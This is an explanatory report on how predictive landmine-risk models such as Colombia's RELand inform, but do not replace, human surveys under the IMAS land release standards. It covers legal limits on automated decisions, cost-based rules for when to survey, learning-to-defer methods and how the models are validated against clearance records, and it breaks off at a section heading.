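# Decision support and automated decisions in humanitarian AI: why predictive models inform human surveys instead of declaring places safe

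## How land is declared safe, and what separates advice from a decision

Humanitarian organisations use predictive models to estimate where landmines lie, when hunger will worsen and which households should receive aid. Some of these models provide decision support, meaning that a person weighs the output with other information, makes the decision and is responsible for it. Others produce automated decisions, which take effect without a person judging the individual case. Many organisations also use the term "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which a person must approve, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. Mine action, the field that deals with landmines and other explosive remnants of war, illustrates the difference well because its organisations have documented in some detail who may declare land safe and on what basis.

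RELand, a landmine risk model for Colombia, is designed to support decisions. It divides a region into squares 500 metres on a side and scores each one for how likely it is to be hazardous, based on past mine incidents, terrain and traces of armed groups. A web map shows demining organisations where the high scores cluster. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents the map as an input to the surveys that follow a war and rules out its use as "an automatic real-time decision system" that pronounces areas safe or unsafe. Survey teams should collect more evidence in the high-scoring squares first, and consider every prediction alongside expert knowledge and any other information they have. The researchers share the map only with related non-profits, not the general public, because someone who wanted to hurt a community could also use it.

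Dulce Rubio and colleagues concede that models that are not data-driven might represent the logic of war better where real-time data are hard to get. They make this claim in one sentence and do not test it. RELand is data-driven, meaning that it learned its rules from past records. In a knowledge-based model, people write the rules from expert understanding, such as military doctrine. The reasoning is probably that incident reports and demining results arrive late, if at all, during a war, while someone who knows how an armed group guards its coca fields can still make a fair guess at where it lays mines.

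### From first suspicion to handover

Land release is the mine-action process of showing with evidence that suspected land is free of explosive hazards and returning it to use. It developed in response to surveys that marked too much land as suspect. According to the research publication Landmine Monitor (2010), earlier surveys had greatly overestimated the size of hazardous areas or put them in the wrong place, and teams had then cleared ground that contained no hazards. In June 2009 the United Nations issued three new standards that put survey ahead of clearance. The central one is *Land Release* (2009), numbered 07.11 in the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) maintains. The IMAS review board endorsed clearer wording for the series in April 2013 (Gray, 2014, *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series*). The description below uses the text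 as amended in February 2019, which remained current until January 2026.

Staff start with a desk review of the database of hazardous areas. They remove duplicate and mistaken entries and order a new survey where the old one looks unreliable. UNMAS calls this screening important but does not count it as part of land release. Staff do not hand over any land on the basis of these corrections.

The next step is non-technical survey, in which surveyors collect evidence of contamination from records, interviews and observation without entering suspected ground. Indirect evidence supports a suspicion of contamination. It includes good farmland that nobody uses, reports from residents or former combatants, mine records of doubtful reliability, and accidents that nobody can pinpoint. Direct evidence ties explosives to a specific place, through sightings of mine parts or craters, detonations set off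 by animals or fires, or accidents at a known location. Surveyors classify an area with direct evidence as a confirmed hazardous area, and one with only indirect evidence as a suspected hazardous area.

At this stage, UNMAS does not accept fear alone as grounds for an entry in the database, even when it keeps people off the land. A place also does not become a suspected area just because surveyors cannot reach it or know little about it. Both rules matter for a model like RELand, which can produce a number for every square on the map, including squares that no surveyor has visited.

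A suspected or confirmed area becomes cancelled land if non-technical survey finds no evidence of contamination. If doubt remains, teams can carry out a technical survey, in which they physically investigate the suspected ground with detectors, machines or animals. Ground where they find no evidence of contamination becomes reduced land. Deminers then clear the remaining ground by removing or destroying all the specified hazards down to a specified depth, and it becomes cleared land. The main tool for clearance is still the metal detector, which can raise up to 100 false alarms for each real item, according to *Land Release Research Agenda*, a paper from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) (Rabie and Basto, 2026). A deminer typically has to dig up each signal by hand. Survey comes first because clearance is so slow, though UNMAS lets teams change the order where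 local conditions call for it.

The process depends on "all reasonable effort", the minimum acceptable level of effort, which teams reach when doing more would be unreasonable given the results they could expect. A team that found nothing must be able to show that its efforts could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination had there been any. A team that found contamination must be able to show the same for finding and removing all of it. UNMAS also asks for the same level of confidence whether land has been cancelled, reduced or cleared, so a surveyor who cancels a field after a week of interviews is making as strong a claim as a deminer who has worked across it with a detector.

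IMAS 07.11 assigns duties, but national rules determine who signs off. The national mine action authority, usually a government body or a committee of several ministries, accredits demining organisations, sets the criteria for cancelling and reducing land, and monitors land after release. The accredited organisation carries out the survey or clearance, documents its work and findings, and must consult affected communities, including women, on every decision to cancel, reduce or hand over land. Countries differ in how much the authority decides case by case. In Lebanon, the national centre, LMAC, decides whether a non-technical survey leads to technical survey, clearance or immediate release. In every country, the authority must turn "all reasonable effort" into guidance that teams there can follow, which IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* describes as the central challenge for these bodies.

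At handover, the organisation passes the site and its documents to the authority, in effect vouching for the work. Under an approved national policy, the authority's acceptance implies that the government considers the remaining risk tolerably low, so the state is in effect vouching that the work was enough.

Liability follows the same division. If someone later finds a mine on released land, UNMAS would have investigators check whether the organisation followed the agreed policy. In principle, an organisation that did so is not liable, but one that was grossly negligent, lacked accreditation or departed grossly from the agreed approach is liable. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* describes the legal and financial risk that organisations and governments face where these questions are unsettled, and the doubt about returning land to use at all. This seems to mean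 that a team could use a predictive model's risk scores to choose which villages to interview first and keep its protection from liability. But if the team cancelled land because the score was low, in a country whose policy has no place for scores, it would struggle to show that it had followed the policy.

### The revision of January 2026

The standard changed in January 2026. Its drafters and users discussed the new version in Geneva three months later, and UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) summarises the discussion. Armen Harutyunyan of the GICHD, who chaired the technical working group, called the new version the first major revision since 2008. It merges two earlier standards, IMAS 07.10 and 07.11, into one simpler text. It also defines terms that the field had long used informally, including direct and indirect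 evidence. The 2019 text gave examples of each but left the criteria to national authorities.

The new edition replaces the terms "non-technical" and "technical" with "non-intrusive" and "intrusive" interventions. The change is appealing partly because of drones. A drone carrying radar is highly technical equipment, but its operator never sets foot on the ground being surveyed, so its work was hard to classify under the old terms. According to Harutyunyan, the revised standard explicitly recognises that remote sensing, which gathers data from the air or from satellites, can serve the purpose of technical survey "when properly trialed". Rabie and Basto likewise list remote sensing among the possible intrusive methods, along with detectors, machines and animals. They define intrusive methods as those that disturb the subsurface or examine it, so a method evidently doesn't have to touch the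 soil to count as intrusive.

Angela De Santis, a working group member from the Fondation Suisse de Déminage, considered a different change the most important. She said land is now released because the evidence meets nationally defined criteria, whatever activity produced it. The evidence should be judged by its strength and quality, and by whether separate sources agree. The 2019 text already required no fixed sequence of activities and called for equal confidence whichever route was taken. But it still defined cancelled land as land released by non-technical survey and reduced land as land released by technical survey, so the label on a field recorded which activity had released it.

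People at the meeting saw this freedom differently. James Cowan, who runs The HALO Trust, a large demining charity, called the new standard "a permission structure" for acting on evidence and cancelling land that does not need clearing. His organisation's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in under 18 months, a sign of the pressure behind the argument. Fadi Alsaleh, director of Syria's new mine action centre, said it was difficult to speed up clearance while basing every decision on evidence. Rabie Al Jawashi, who founded a Libyan demining organisation that first piloted drones in 2016, said it was still unresolved ten years on whether a drone survey can stand alone. The Libyan Mine Action Centre raised concerns about bringing artificial intelligence into national standards while staying accountable to communities.

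### Whether a risk score could count as evidence

If evidence can come from any source, a model's score may qualify, depending on whether it would be used to place land under suspicion or to remove that suspicion.

The 2019 list of indirect evidence includes "analysis of other known contamination areas, tactics and historical sources", which is close to what a landmine risk model does. A high score could therefore help to justify designating a suspected hazardous area, most plausibly together with evidence from the place itself. But a suspected area needs a boundary, and a risk score can often only rank squares, without showing where the boundary should go. If an authority set the cutoff score too low, it would recreate the oversized suspected areas that land release was meant to shrink.

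The case for using a score to lift a suspicion is much weaker. The release criterion requires an effort that would probably have found any contamination present. A low score shows that a square resembles others where teams found no mines, not that anyone made such an effort there. It may be low merely because the residents fled before anyone could report an accident. A drone image, by contrast, is at least an observation of the field in question, but Rabie and Basto note that remote sensing still cannot reliably estimate what lies below the surface.

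Under the 2019 text, new information that offers no evidence of contamination, and leads to no suspected or confirmed area, should not be recorded as cancelled land. If an agency ran a model over a whole province and got low scores for ten thousand squares that nobody had ever suspected, it could not report those squares as cancelled.

De Santis's point about agreement between sources raises a further problem, because a model and a planner who agree that an area looks dangerous, or harmless, may both be relying on the same records. In Colombia, government agencies and demining organisations plan their work mainly from the national database of past mine incidents, and Dulce Rubio and colleagues use the same incidents as one of their model's main predictors. Interviews with residents who have never reported anything to the database would be a better check on either.

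A fair objection is that non-technical survey also cancels land without anyone entering it, and relies heavily on communities' memories, which Rabie and Basto say can fade as people move away. A national authority could run a model over land that teams have since searched thoroughly, count the mines in the low-scoring squares, and compare the total with the number later found on land that surveyors had cancelled after interviews. If the model missed fewer, excluding it on principle would be hard to justify, particularly under a standard based on the strength of evidence rather than its source.

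Rabie and Basto wrote in June 2026 that it is still an open research question which quality checks and accreditation would make remote-sensing results credible evidence for releasing land. For predictive analytics, they ask how it could help identify hazardous areas and draw their boundaries. Among the detection technologies they review, only the metal detector has its own test and evaluation protocol within the IMAS framework. Drones with cameras and radar still lack an accepted test, and a statistical model is probably further from having one. For now, a model's score can help direct a survey and perhaps support a suspicion that an area is hazardous. It could support release only as a minor part of a file built on field evidence, unless a national authority tests the model and writes it into its own criteria.

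### From ranking to automatic action

Systems range from those that rank places, as RELand does, to those that act by themselves. The easiest way to tell the types apart is to ask what happens if the responsible person does nothing. The mine-action examples here are hypothetical.

| Form | Example | If the responsible person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A map orders squares by risk score | No area changes status |
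| Recommendation | The system proposes that an official cancel one named area | The area stays suspected |
| Default | The proposed cancellation takes effect after two weeks unless an official objects | The area becomes cancelled land |
| Automatic action | The database cancels an area once its score falls below a cut-off | The area is already cancelled land |

A default that releases a field unless an official objects does not meet the definition of a human in the loop, because nobody has to approve the change before it takes effect. If the official is on leave and does not respond, the field is released anyway.

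Ranking areas has consequences even though it changes no area's status. According to a Ukrainian official at the meeting UNMAS reported on, Ukraine used an automated prioritisation tool called GRIT to form part of its 2026 demining plan. Where money and teams are short, an area's rank determines how many seasons a farmer waits for clearance. Under the 2019 text of the land release policy, an authority may give low priority to a hazardous area that has little impact on a community, but may not cancel the area for that reason alone. The same rule would suit risk scores, so that a low score could lower an area's priority but could not by itself cancel the area. The authority can revise the ranking at the next planning round, but someone may step on a mine before then.

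The form of a system's output only partly shows whether the system gives advice or makes the decision. A better test is who takes the step that is hard to undo, and whether that person has the time, information and authority to refuse. In land release, that step is the release itself. To allow for mistakes, UNMAS says authorities should monitor released land and move cancelled land back to confirmed status if direct evidence of contamination appears. But that evidence may come from an explosion, and families may already be ploughing the field by then.

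Any of the three conditions can fail without a change to the organisation chart. An official who must sign 400 cancellations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An official who sees only the score has no grounds to disagree with it. An official who must explain every refusal to a superior but no approvals has little authority in practice. In all three cases there is a human in the loop, but the score nearly determines the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can undermine a reviewer's independence even when all three conditions are met.

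A survey team that works as RELand's designers intend is in a stronger position than any of these officials because it visits the area, talks to people whose knowledge never entered the model, and reports before anything happens to the land. The process is weakest in the squares the team never visits. A low score can keep surveyors away from a mined hillside for years without anyone signing a decision.

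### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law also separates advice from decisions when automated systems are used to make decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

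In guidelines adopted before the regulation took effect, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision is still "solely" automated if the human contributes only a token gesture, such as a clerk pressing a button at the end.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on another way around the rules, splitting the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and how it was calculated. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only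 supplied information and its clients made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether that argument was correct.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also noted that SCHUFA's reading would have left applicants without an explanation. The agency would not owe them one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced. Describing a score as advice therefore does not settle the supplier's legal position, which also depends on how recipients use the score.

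Applied to mine action, that reasoning would be a problem for a model developer whose clients stopped surveying low-scoring land. But Article 22 may not cover land scores, because it protects people from decisions about themselves, and the regulation covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A RELand score describes 25 hectares of ground. A family living next to that ground may have much more at stake than a loan applicant, since an error could kill one of them, but the score contains no information about them as individuals.

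The Court of Justice reads "relating to" a person broadly, so information about something else, such as land, can fall under data protection law because of its purpose or effect. Ukraine's programme to pay for demining farmland shows how that might happen. According to UNMAS, a farmer applies to have land demined, and a government centre checks whether the application is eligible before it opens a tender. If a risk score for the plot settled eligibility, it would determine the outcome of a named person's application, and a rule like Article 22 might well apply. The rule would be far less likely to apply to a regional map that ranks squares for survey.

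### Rules that humanitarian bodies set for themselves

The regulation also has limited reach over some of the organisations that do this work. A charity established in the EU must comply with it, but UN agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have privileges and immunities under international law and generally follow their own data protection rules.

The ICRC adopted its own rules on personal data in 2015 and publishes a data protection handbook for the wider humanitarian sector. On automated decisions about individuals, the handbook stays close to the European position, which calls for human intervention when the effects on a person are serious. In a 2019 paper on machine learning in armed conflict, the ICRC argued more broadly that these tools should support human decision-makers, not replace them. That principle does not depend on personal data, so it applies to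 decisions about minefields as well as aid recipients.

The UN system's principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence, which the heads of its agencies endorsed in 2022, go further than Article 22 on paper. As a rule, UN organisations must not leave life-and-death decisions, or other decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, to AI systems, and a human must be able to override a system's output. The principle applies because of what is at stake, whatever kind of data is involved. Declaring ground free of mines is a life-and-death decision on any ordinary reading, so the principle covers the case that Article 22 seems to miss.

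No outsider can enforce these rules. The loan applicant in Germany could take SCHUFA to court, but a farmer who believes that a UN agency gave too much weight to a risk map has no comparable route under the agency's AI principles and would have to turn to the national authority that accepted the land. In practice, the farmer's protection therefore depends mostly on the national criteria for release, on whether those criteria mention predictive models, and on how well the authority can check the file behind each released field.

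## The decision theory: error costs, rare hazards and the value of looking first

Accuracy can mislead a national authority deciding whether to accept a model's scores as evidence for release, though it is probably the first thing the authority would ask about. Mines are rare in most regions, so a model can be right nearly every time and still miss the mines that kill people.

### Three mined squares among the safe ones

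Suppose a region has 2,000 squares of the size RELand uses, and 32 of them contain mines. The base rate, or share of squares that are hazardous, is then 1.6%, as in RELand's Colombian data. Suppose also that a model flags 90% of the mined squares (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones (its false positive rate).

This model flags about 226 squares. About 29 of them contain mines, and the other 197 or so are clean, which makes them false positives. The model marks the remaining 1,774 or so squares as safe, including about 3 that contain mines, which are false negatives.

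The model classifies 90% of the squares correctly. A rule that called every square safe would be right for 98.4% of them but miss all 32 mined ones, so accuracy is close to useless here. A more informative measure is the share of squares the model calls safe that are free of mines, which is 99.8%. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Dulce Rubio and colleagues note that a false negative puts lives at risk, while a false positive sends resources to the wrong place. False positives outnumber false negatives by about 60 to 1 in the example, so a developer who counted all errors equally would work on the false alarms and hardly notice the three mined squares the model missed.

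### When a survey is worth its cost

The costs can go into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a square contains mines, L the loss if the authority releases a mined square, S the cost of a survey, and m the chance that a survey of a mined square misses the mines.

If the authority releases the square without a survey, the expected loss is pL. If it surveys first, it pays S for certain and still faces an expected loss of pmL, because some surveys miss. Surveying is better when S + pmL is less than pL, which rearranges to:

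p(1 − m)L > S

The left side is the chance that the survey finds mines, multiplied by L, the loss that finding them prevents. L is an average over all wrongly released squares, including those where nobody ever steps on a mine, and it should exclude what the authority would spend on clearing or fencing off the mines once it found them.

For squares the model does not flag, p is about 0.18%. If surveys miss 5% of mined squares, surveying these squares is worthwhile once L exceeds about 580 times S. For flagged squares, the threshold is only about 8 times S. The table changes one assumption at a time.

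| Illustrative case | Chance that the square contains mines | Surveying pays if L exceeds S by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Passed square, original assumptions | 0.18% | 580 |
| Recall rises to 99% | 0.02% | 5,800 |
| Recall falls to 70% | 0.54% | 195 |
| Base rate is 0.4% | 0.04% | 2,400 |
| Base rate is 5% | 0.58% | 180 |
| False positive rate rises to 30% | 0.23% | 450 |
| Survey misses half of mined squares | 0.18% | 1,100 |
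| Flagged square, original assumptions | 12.8% | 8 |
| Any square, no model | 1.6% | 66 |

The safety of the passed squares depends mostly on recall and the base rate. The false positive rate has little effect on safety, but it determines how many clean squares the teams visit. The survey's miss rate matters little until it becomes large, which could happen in a village whose residents have all left.

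The cost of a survey, S, depends heavily on its type, and so does the value of L needed to justify it. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), a brief from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Agrocenter, prices non-technical survey at about $6 a hectare and technical survey at $3,050. A 25-hectare square would therefore cost about $150 or $76,000 to survey. Surveying a passed square would be justified only if L exceeded about $88,000 for non-technical survey or $44 million for technical survey.

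Estimating L requires putting a monetary value on a life. Michael Cameron and colleagues asked people in rural Cambodia to trade money against the risk of dying in a landmine accident, and their answers implied a value of $0.4 million per life. Most earlier studies of clearance had counted only the income a victim would have earned, about $2,000 over a lifetime in Cambodia. At $0.4 million per life, non-technical survey of the passed squares is worth its cost if releasing five mined squares by mistake would cause about one death. At $2,000, each mined square released would have to cause 44 deaths. These results combine Ukrainian prices with Cambodian values of life, so only their rough size is meaningful. They still suggest that there is a strong case for looking first through interviews and records, but a weak one for sending detector teams across every low-scoring square.

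Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one the doctor should treat without further tests, and between them the doctor should test. For land, the corresponding choices are to release, to clear and to survey. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the standard version recommends too little testing when a test gives graded results, because it treats the test's error rates as fixed. Surveys also give graded results, and a surveyor who knows that a square scored high can demand more evidence before cancelling it. A rule with a fixed m therefore probably undervalues surveys a little.

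### What waiting costs

So far the rule leaves out delay. A field may lie idle for years while its owner waits for a survey team. If D is the loss from that wait, surveying is better only when p(1 − m)L exceeds S + D.

D can easily be the largest cost. KSE Agrocenter estimates that contaminated farmland in Ukraine loses about $930 of revenue per hectare each year and assumes a 30% profit margin. An idle square of farmland therefore loses about $7,000 of profit a year, more than 45 times the price of its non-technical survey. If a wrongly released square would cause one death on average, valued at $0.4 million, surveying a passed square stops being worthwhile once the wait exceeds about four weeks. If the authority values a life at ten times that amount, the limit rises to nearly a year.

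Actual waits can be much longer. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that Ukraine could need around 80 years to release all its potentially contaminated land. The losses also extend well beyond farms. UNMAS puts the cost of explosive hazards to Ukraine at $11.2 billion a year, and *Clearing the Path for the Future*, from the UN Development Coordination Office, lists disrupted transport alongside unused land among the main causes of loss. If the only road to a clinic runs through a suspected square, the community loses far more than a season's wheat.

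Closing land also does not keep everyone off it. People need firewood, water and pasture. In Ukraine, The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) describes a site where HALO started work after a serviceman collecting firewood stepped on a mine. Syria has recorded more than 2,100 casualties since December 2024, according to UNMAS, and people returning home are especially vulnerable because they do not know where the dangers are. Let a be the share of L that happens before a survey is finished, because people enter the land anyway. The survey can prevent only the rest, so the condition becomes:

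p(1 − a)(1 − m)L > S + D

If half the harm comes during the wait, L has to be about 1,170 times the combined cost of survey and delay, instead of 580.

Caution in one place can also lead to deaths in another. Qala-i-Kashif, near Kabul, was a battleground in 1994. According to Paterson (2011), unexploded ordnance on 3,900 square metres there caused up to 20 casualties before anyone cleared it in 2008–09, for an estimated $1,600. Yet clearance teams often work on land that turns out to be clean. In Ukraine in 2025, teams cleared 41.4 square kilometres as possible cluster munition areas, and 38.4 of those contained no cluster munition remnants, according to government data in Mine Action Review's report. HALO and the Fondation Suisse de Déminage did find fragments of exploded submunitions on some of the land where they found no live ones. At KSE Agrocenter's price, clearing those 38.4 square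 kilometres would cost about $113 million.

This is a serious case for releasing some land on remote evidence alone. No method brings the risk to zero, and surveys miss mines too. An authority that refuses to accept three mined squares among 1,774 also has to count the farmers who go bankrupt, the patients who detour around the land, and the people who die on mined land that teams haven't reached because they were busy elsewhere. At the Geneva meeting on the new land release standard, the World Food Programme reasonably asked whether mine action is too slow, too safe or too expensive.

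The case for releasing land without a survey is strongest for fields that farmers have already ploughed for several seasons, where the model's score is low, nobody has reported an accident and no survey team will come for years. Ploughing is a crude physical test, and people are already exposed, so an official release changes little. Ukraine's database now has a satellite layer showing cultivated land, which helps decide where survey teams should return. But under its national standards, farming alone is not enough evidence to cancel a suspected area.

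Elsewhere the case is weaker, because most of the wait is for a survey to begin. Non-technical survey of all 1,774 passed squares would cost about $266,000 at $6 a hectare. If all of them are farmland, leaving them idle loses more than $12 million in profit each year. An authority that can hire enough interviewers to reach a square within four weeks has little reason to skip the visit. An official release can also raise L, because someone who has been crossing a field warily on foot may bring a tractor and children once the government calls it safe. The people who gain from faster release, such as landowners and donors, may not be the labourers who face the danger when ploughing.

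The calculation also assumes that p really is 0.18%, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Ranking when surveys are scarce

Suppose the teams can survey only 200 squares this season. They will find about 3 mined squares if they choose at random, and about 24 if they choose from the 226 that the model flagged. The model helps as long as it ranks mined squares above clean ones more often than chance would. Even if every score were ten times too high, the teams would visit the same squares in the same order.

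Releasing land is different because the predicted probability itself must be accurate. If 1% of the squares scored at 0.2% contain mines, an authority that releases them will release five times as many mined squares as it expected, even if the model ranked every square correctly.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues chose some of their measures with ranking in mind. One of these, reverse height, is the average number of clean squares ranked above each mined square. It roughly indicates how many wasted visits the ranking would cause. But the average can be low even when one mined square is near the bottom of the list, and a team that wants to find every mine has to search down to that square.

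Under the survey rule, teams with a fixed budget should start where p(1 − m)L is largest relative to S, which is not always the most dangerous square. A square beside a school may deserve a visit before a remote hillside with a higher score. Ukraine's GRIT tool uses some of the same factors. According to Mine Action Review, it gives the highest priority to plots where demining would be relatively simple and safe and would bring large social, economic or environmental benefits.

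The two uses also fail differently under distribution shift, a difference between the places or times a model learned from and those where it is used. Suppose the teams take the model to a province where a different armed group laid the mines, and its recall falls from 90% to 60% while everything else stays the same. Teams that survey 200 flagged squares now find about 17 mined ones instead of 24, still more than five times as many as they would find by choosing squares at random. An authority that releases every square the model passes now releases about 13 mined ones instead of 3.

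A larger shift could make the ranking no better than chance, or worse if the new group avoided the places the old one mined. The teams could still notice, because they would keep finding no mines in high-scoring squares. If the authority releases low-scoring squares without visiting them, it may not discover the problem until there is an accident.

An authority could check the assumed rate of 0.18% by surveying a random sample of the passed squares, but this is slow when hazards are rare. If surveyors visited 300 squares and found no mines, the true rate could still plausibly be close to 1%, about five times the assumed rate. Surveying enough squares to trust the figure would mean surveying much of the land the authority had hoped to skip.

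### Models that abstain or defer

A model need not classify every square. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule that a classifier should withhold a classification whenever the expected cost of a wrong one is higher than a fixed cost of withholding it. Under this rule, the model would declare a square safe only if pL, the expected cost of wrongly declaring it safe, were below the cost of referring it to a surveyor. If that cost includes the surveyor's own misses, Chow's rule and the survey rule are the same.

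This compromise, in which the model handles the easy squares and people handle the hard ones, would still refer nearly every square to people unless the model can pick out a much safer group among the passed squares and someone can verify that the group really is safer. With the figures used earlier (a $150 survey, no delay and a loss of $0.4 million), the model could declare a square safe only if p were below about 0.04%, and the passed squares average 0.18%. If it refers nearly everything, it is useful mainly for setting the order of referrals, so its authority is again limited to ranking squares.

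Chow's rule also doesn't account for how good the person is. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, the system also learns where the expert tends to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a study of when ranked decision systems should abstain, identifies this model of the expert as the main difference from its own approach, which checks whether decisions get better as confidence rises. In an abandoned village, a model may be very unsure about the fields, but a surveyor with nobody to interview may do no better, so the system might learn to call for a dog team instead. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers methods of this kind for several experts, where the cost of using each one can vary from case to case.

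In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses both an expert and a piece of information to buy for that expert. They prove a more general form of the survey rule: for a given expert, a source of information is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee.

Montreuil and colleagues also show how a reasonable-looking training method can go wrong. Suppose one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 working alone and 0.90 with a certain source, while a second has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The system should pick the first expert and skip the source. But a method that multiplies a penalty for the choice of expert by a penalty for the choice of source can pick the second, because the 0.90 counts against the first expert even though nobody would choose that combination.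 They propose a different method, which had the lowest average loss at every fee they tested on two datasets, neither involving land, when it could train on all the sources. Training is also hard in general. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that finding the best linear classifier together with its deferral rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It adds that organisations still need practical guidance on where to set the thresholds.

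For mine action, the assumptions about the expert are a bigger obstacle than the computation. Montreuil and colleagues assume that every training record includes the right answer and every expert's unaided judgement. A mine action authority has the right answer only for land that someone has searched thoroughly, and it may have no record of what the surveyor thought beforehand. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a system that starts with no dataset and decides case by case whether to call the expert. In mine action, though, the expert would be a survey team that can miss mines, and the system could then learn that mined land is clear.

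Montreuil and colleagues also assume that experts don't change and that the fee for consulting each one is known. Surveyors get tired and learn, and they may search more or less carefully once they know what the model predicted. The five-hundredth referral of the season may also cost far more than the first, because by then the teams are fully booked.

Even if all these assumptions held, releasing the squares that the model did not refer to a human would be an automated decision, no matter how many others it referred.

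### When harm arrives in minutes

The case for looking first depends on having time to look. A mine can stay in place for decades, so if people keep off the land, a survey next month can prevent almost as much harm as a survey today. If a missile will land in eight minutes, all the harm comes before any survey team could report. In the rule that allows for waiting, a is then 1, so the left side is zero and no value of L makes a survey worthwhile.

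The remaining choice is whether to act on the evidence at hand. If p is the chance of an attack, H the harm a warning would prevent and F the harm a false alarm would cause, it is better to warn when pH is greater than (1 − p)F. If H is 100 times F, it is better to warn whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%, and to accept that most alarms near that level will be false. People cannot check each case before the siren sounds, but they can choose the cut-off in advance, test the system and review its mistakes afterwards, as operators of real warning systems can.

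## Testing landmine predictions against past clearance records

Developers usually test a landmine model on land that teams have already searched. The developers train the model on part of that land, withhold the results for the rest, and compare the model's scores with what the teams found there. These retrospective tests are cheap, put nobody at risk, and provide most of the published evidence on landmine risk models.

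Few studies test landmine predictions against past clearance records. In 2025, Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical studies in *AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*. Of these, 93 were about detecting individual objects in images or sensor readings, and only seven were about predicting which areas are hazardous. The test of RELand is unusually well documented. Dulce Rubio and colleagues released the RELand paper as a preprint in 2023, and a journal published it in June 2024. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

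### The Colombian data

The main test covers 15 municipalities in Antioquia, the Colombian department with the most recorded landmine incidents and victims. Mine action teams had finished work in all 15, and each had mine-free status. A 500-metre square counts as mined if it overlaps a confirmed hazardous area or a cleared area where deminers found mines. Every other square counts as clean.

Waiting until operations finish before labelling land avoids a problem in several older studies, which treated land without a reported incident as free of mines. Such land may contain mines that nobody has stepped on yet. A clean label in Antioquia rests on stronger evidence, though how strong varies. Deminers probably never searched most of the clean squares with a detector, because surveyors found no reason to suspect mines there.

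Each square has 70 features, 57 of them new to landmine prediction. Some describe past incidents, such as the distance to the nearest one and the number within 500 metres. Others relate to armed groups or to things they guarded or attacked, including coca crops, mineral mines and power lines. The rest cover terrain, climate, land use, population and wealth. For features that change over time, the researchers used data up to 2012, when demining began in Colombia, which excludes information that planners would not have had. But they cite 2022 editions of some sources, including the OpenStreetMap layers for roads, schools and buildings. If people built any of these after clearance, the model's input included some information about the outcome.

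### Training against the obvious rule

Distance to the nearest past incident is already a good predictor of where mines are, since armed groups tended to lay them in clusters. But teams that rely on it alone spend time around old incidents where no mines remain, and they miss mines in places where nobody has reported anything.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues tried to correct this with invariant risk minimisation, a training method that Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019. It divides the training data into groups called environments and pushes the model towards rules that work in all of them. RELand has an "easy" environment of places that fit the obvious rule that teams find mines within 500 metres of an incident and not elsewhere. Its "hard" environment contains the exceptions, which are places with an incident nearby but no mines, or with mines but no incident nearby.

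Training then looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the model with parameters θ, and Lₑ(f) is its prediction error in environment e, measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. In the second term, the model's raw output is multiplied by a dummy variable, w. The derivative of the error with respect to w, taken at w = 1, shows whether scaling all the outputs in that environment up or down would reduce the error. If scaling would not help, the derivative is zero and there is no penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

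If a model uses only nearby incidents, its scores all favor the correct answer in the easy environment, so stronger scores would reduce the error. In the hard environment, weaker scores would reduce the error because they all favor the wrong answer. Both derivatives are far from zero, so the penalty is large. Relying more on features that help in both environments, such as land use, can lower the penalty.

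This use of the method is narrower than its name suggests, because the researchers defined environments by whether one particular rule had worked, when they could have treated each municipality as an environment. The penalty therefore discourages overreliance on old incidents, but there is no special reason to expect it to protect against other differences between provinces. The distinction between easy and hard squares is used only in training, since nobody can tell which kind an unsearched square is.

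The penalty had a moderate effect on the model. The seven features describing nearby incidents carry about 21% of the total weight in RELand, compared with 26% in the same network without the penalty. Incidents within 500 metres gained weight, from 5.5% to 11.3%, while incidents farther away lost most of theirs.

### What a team can tell a village

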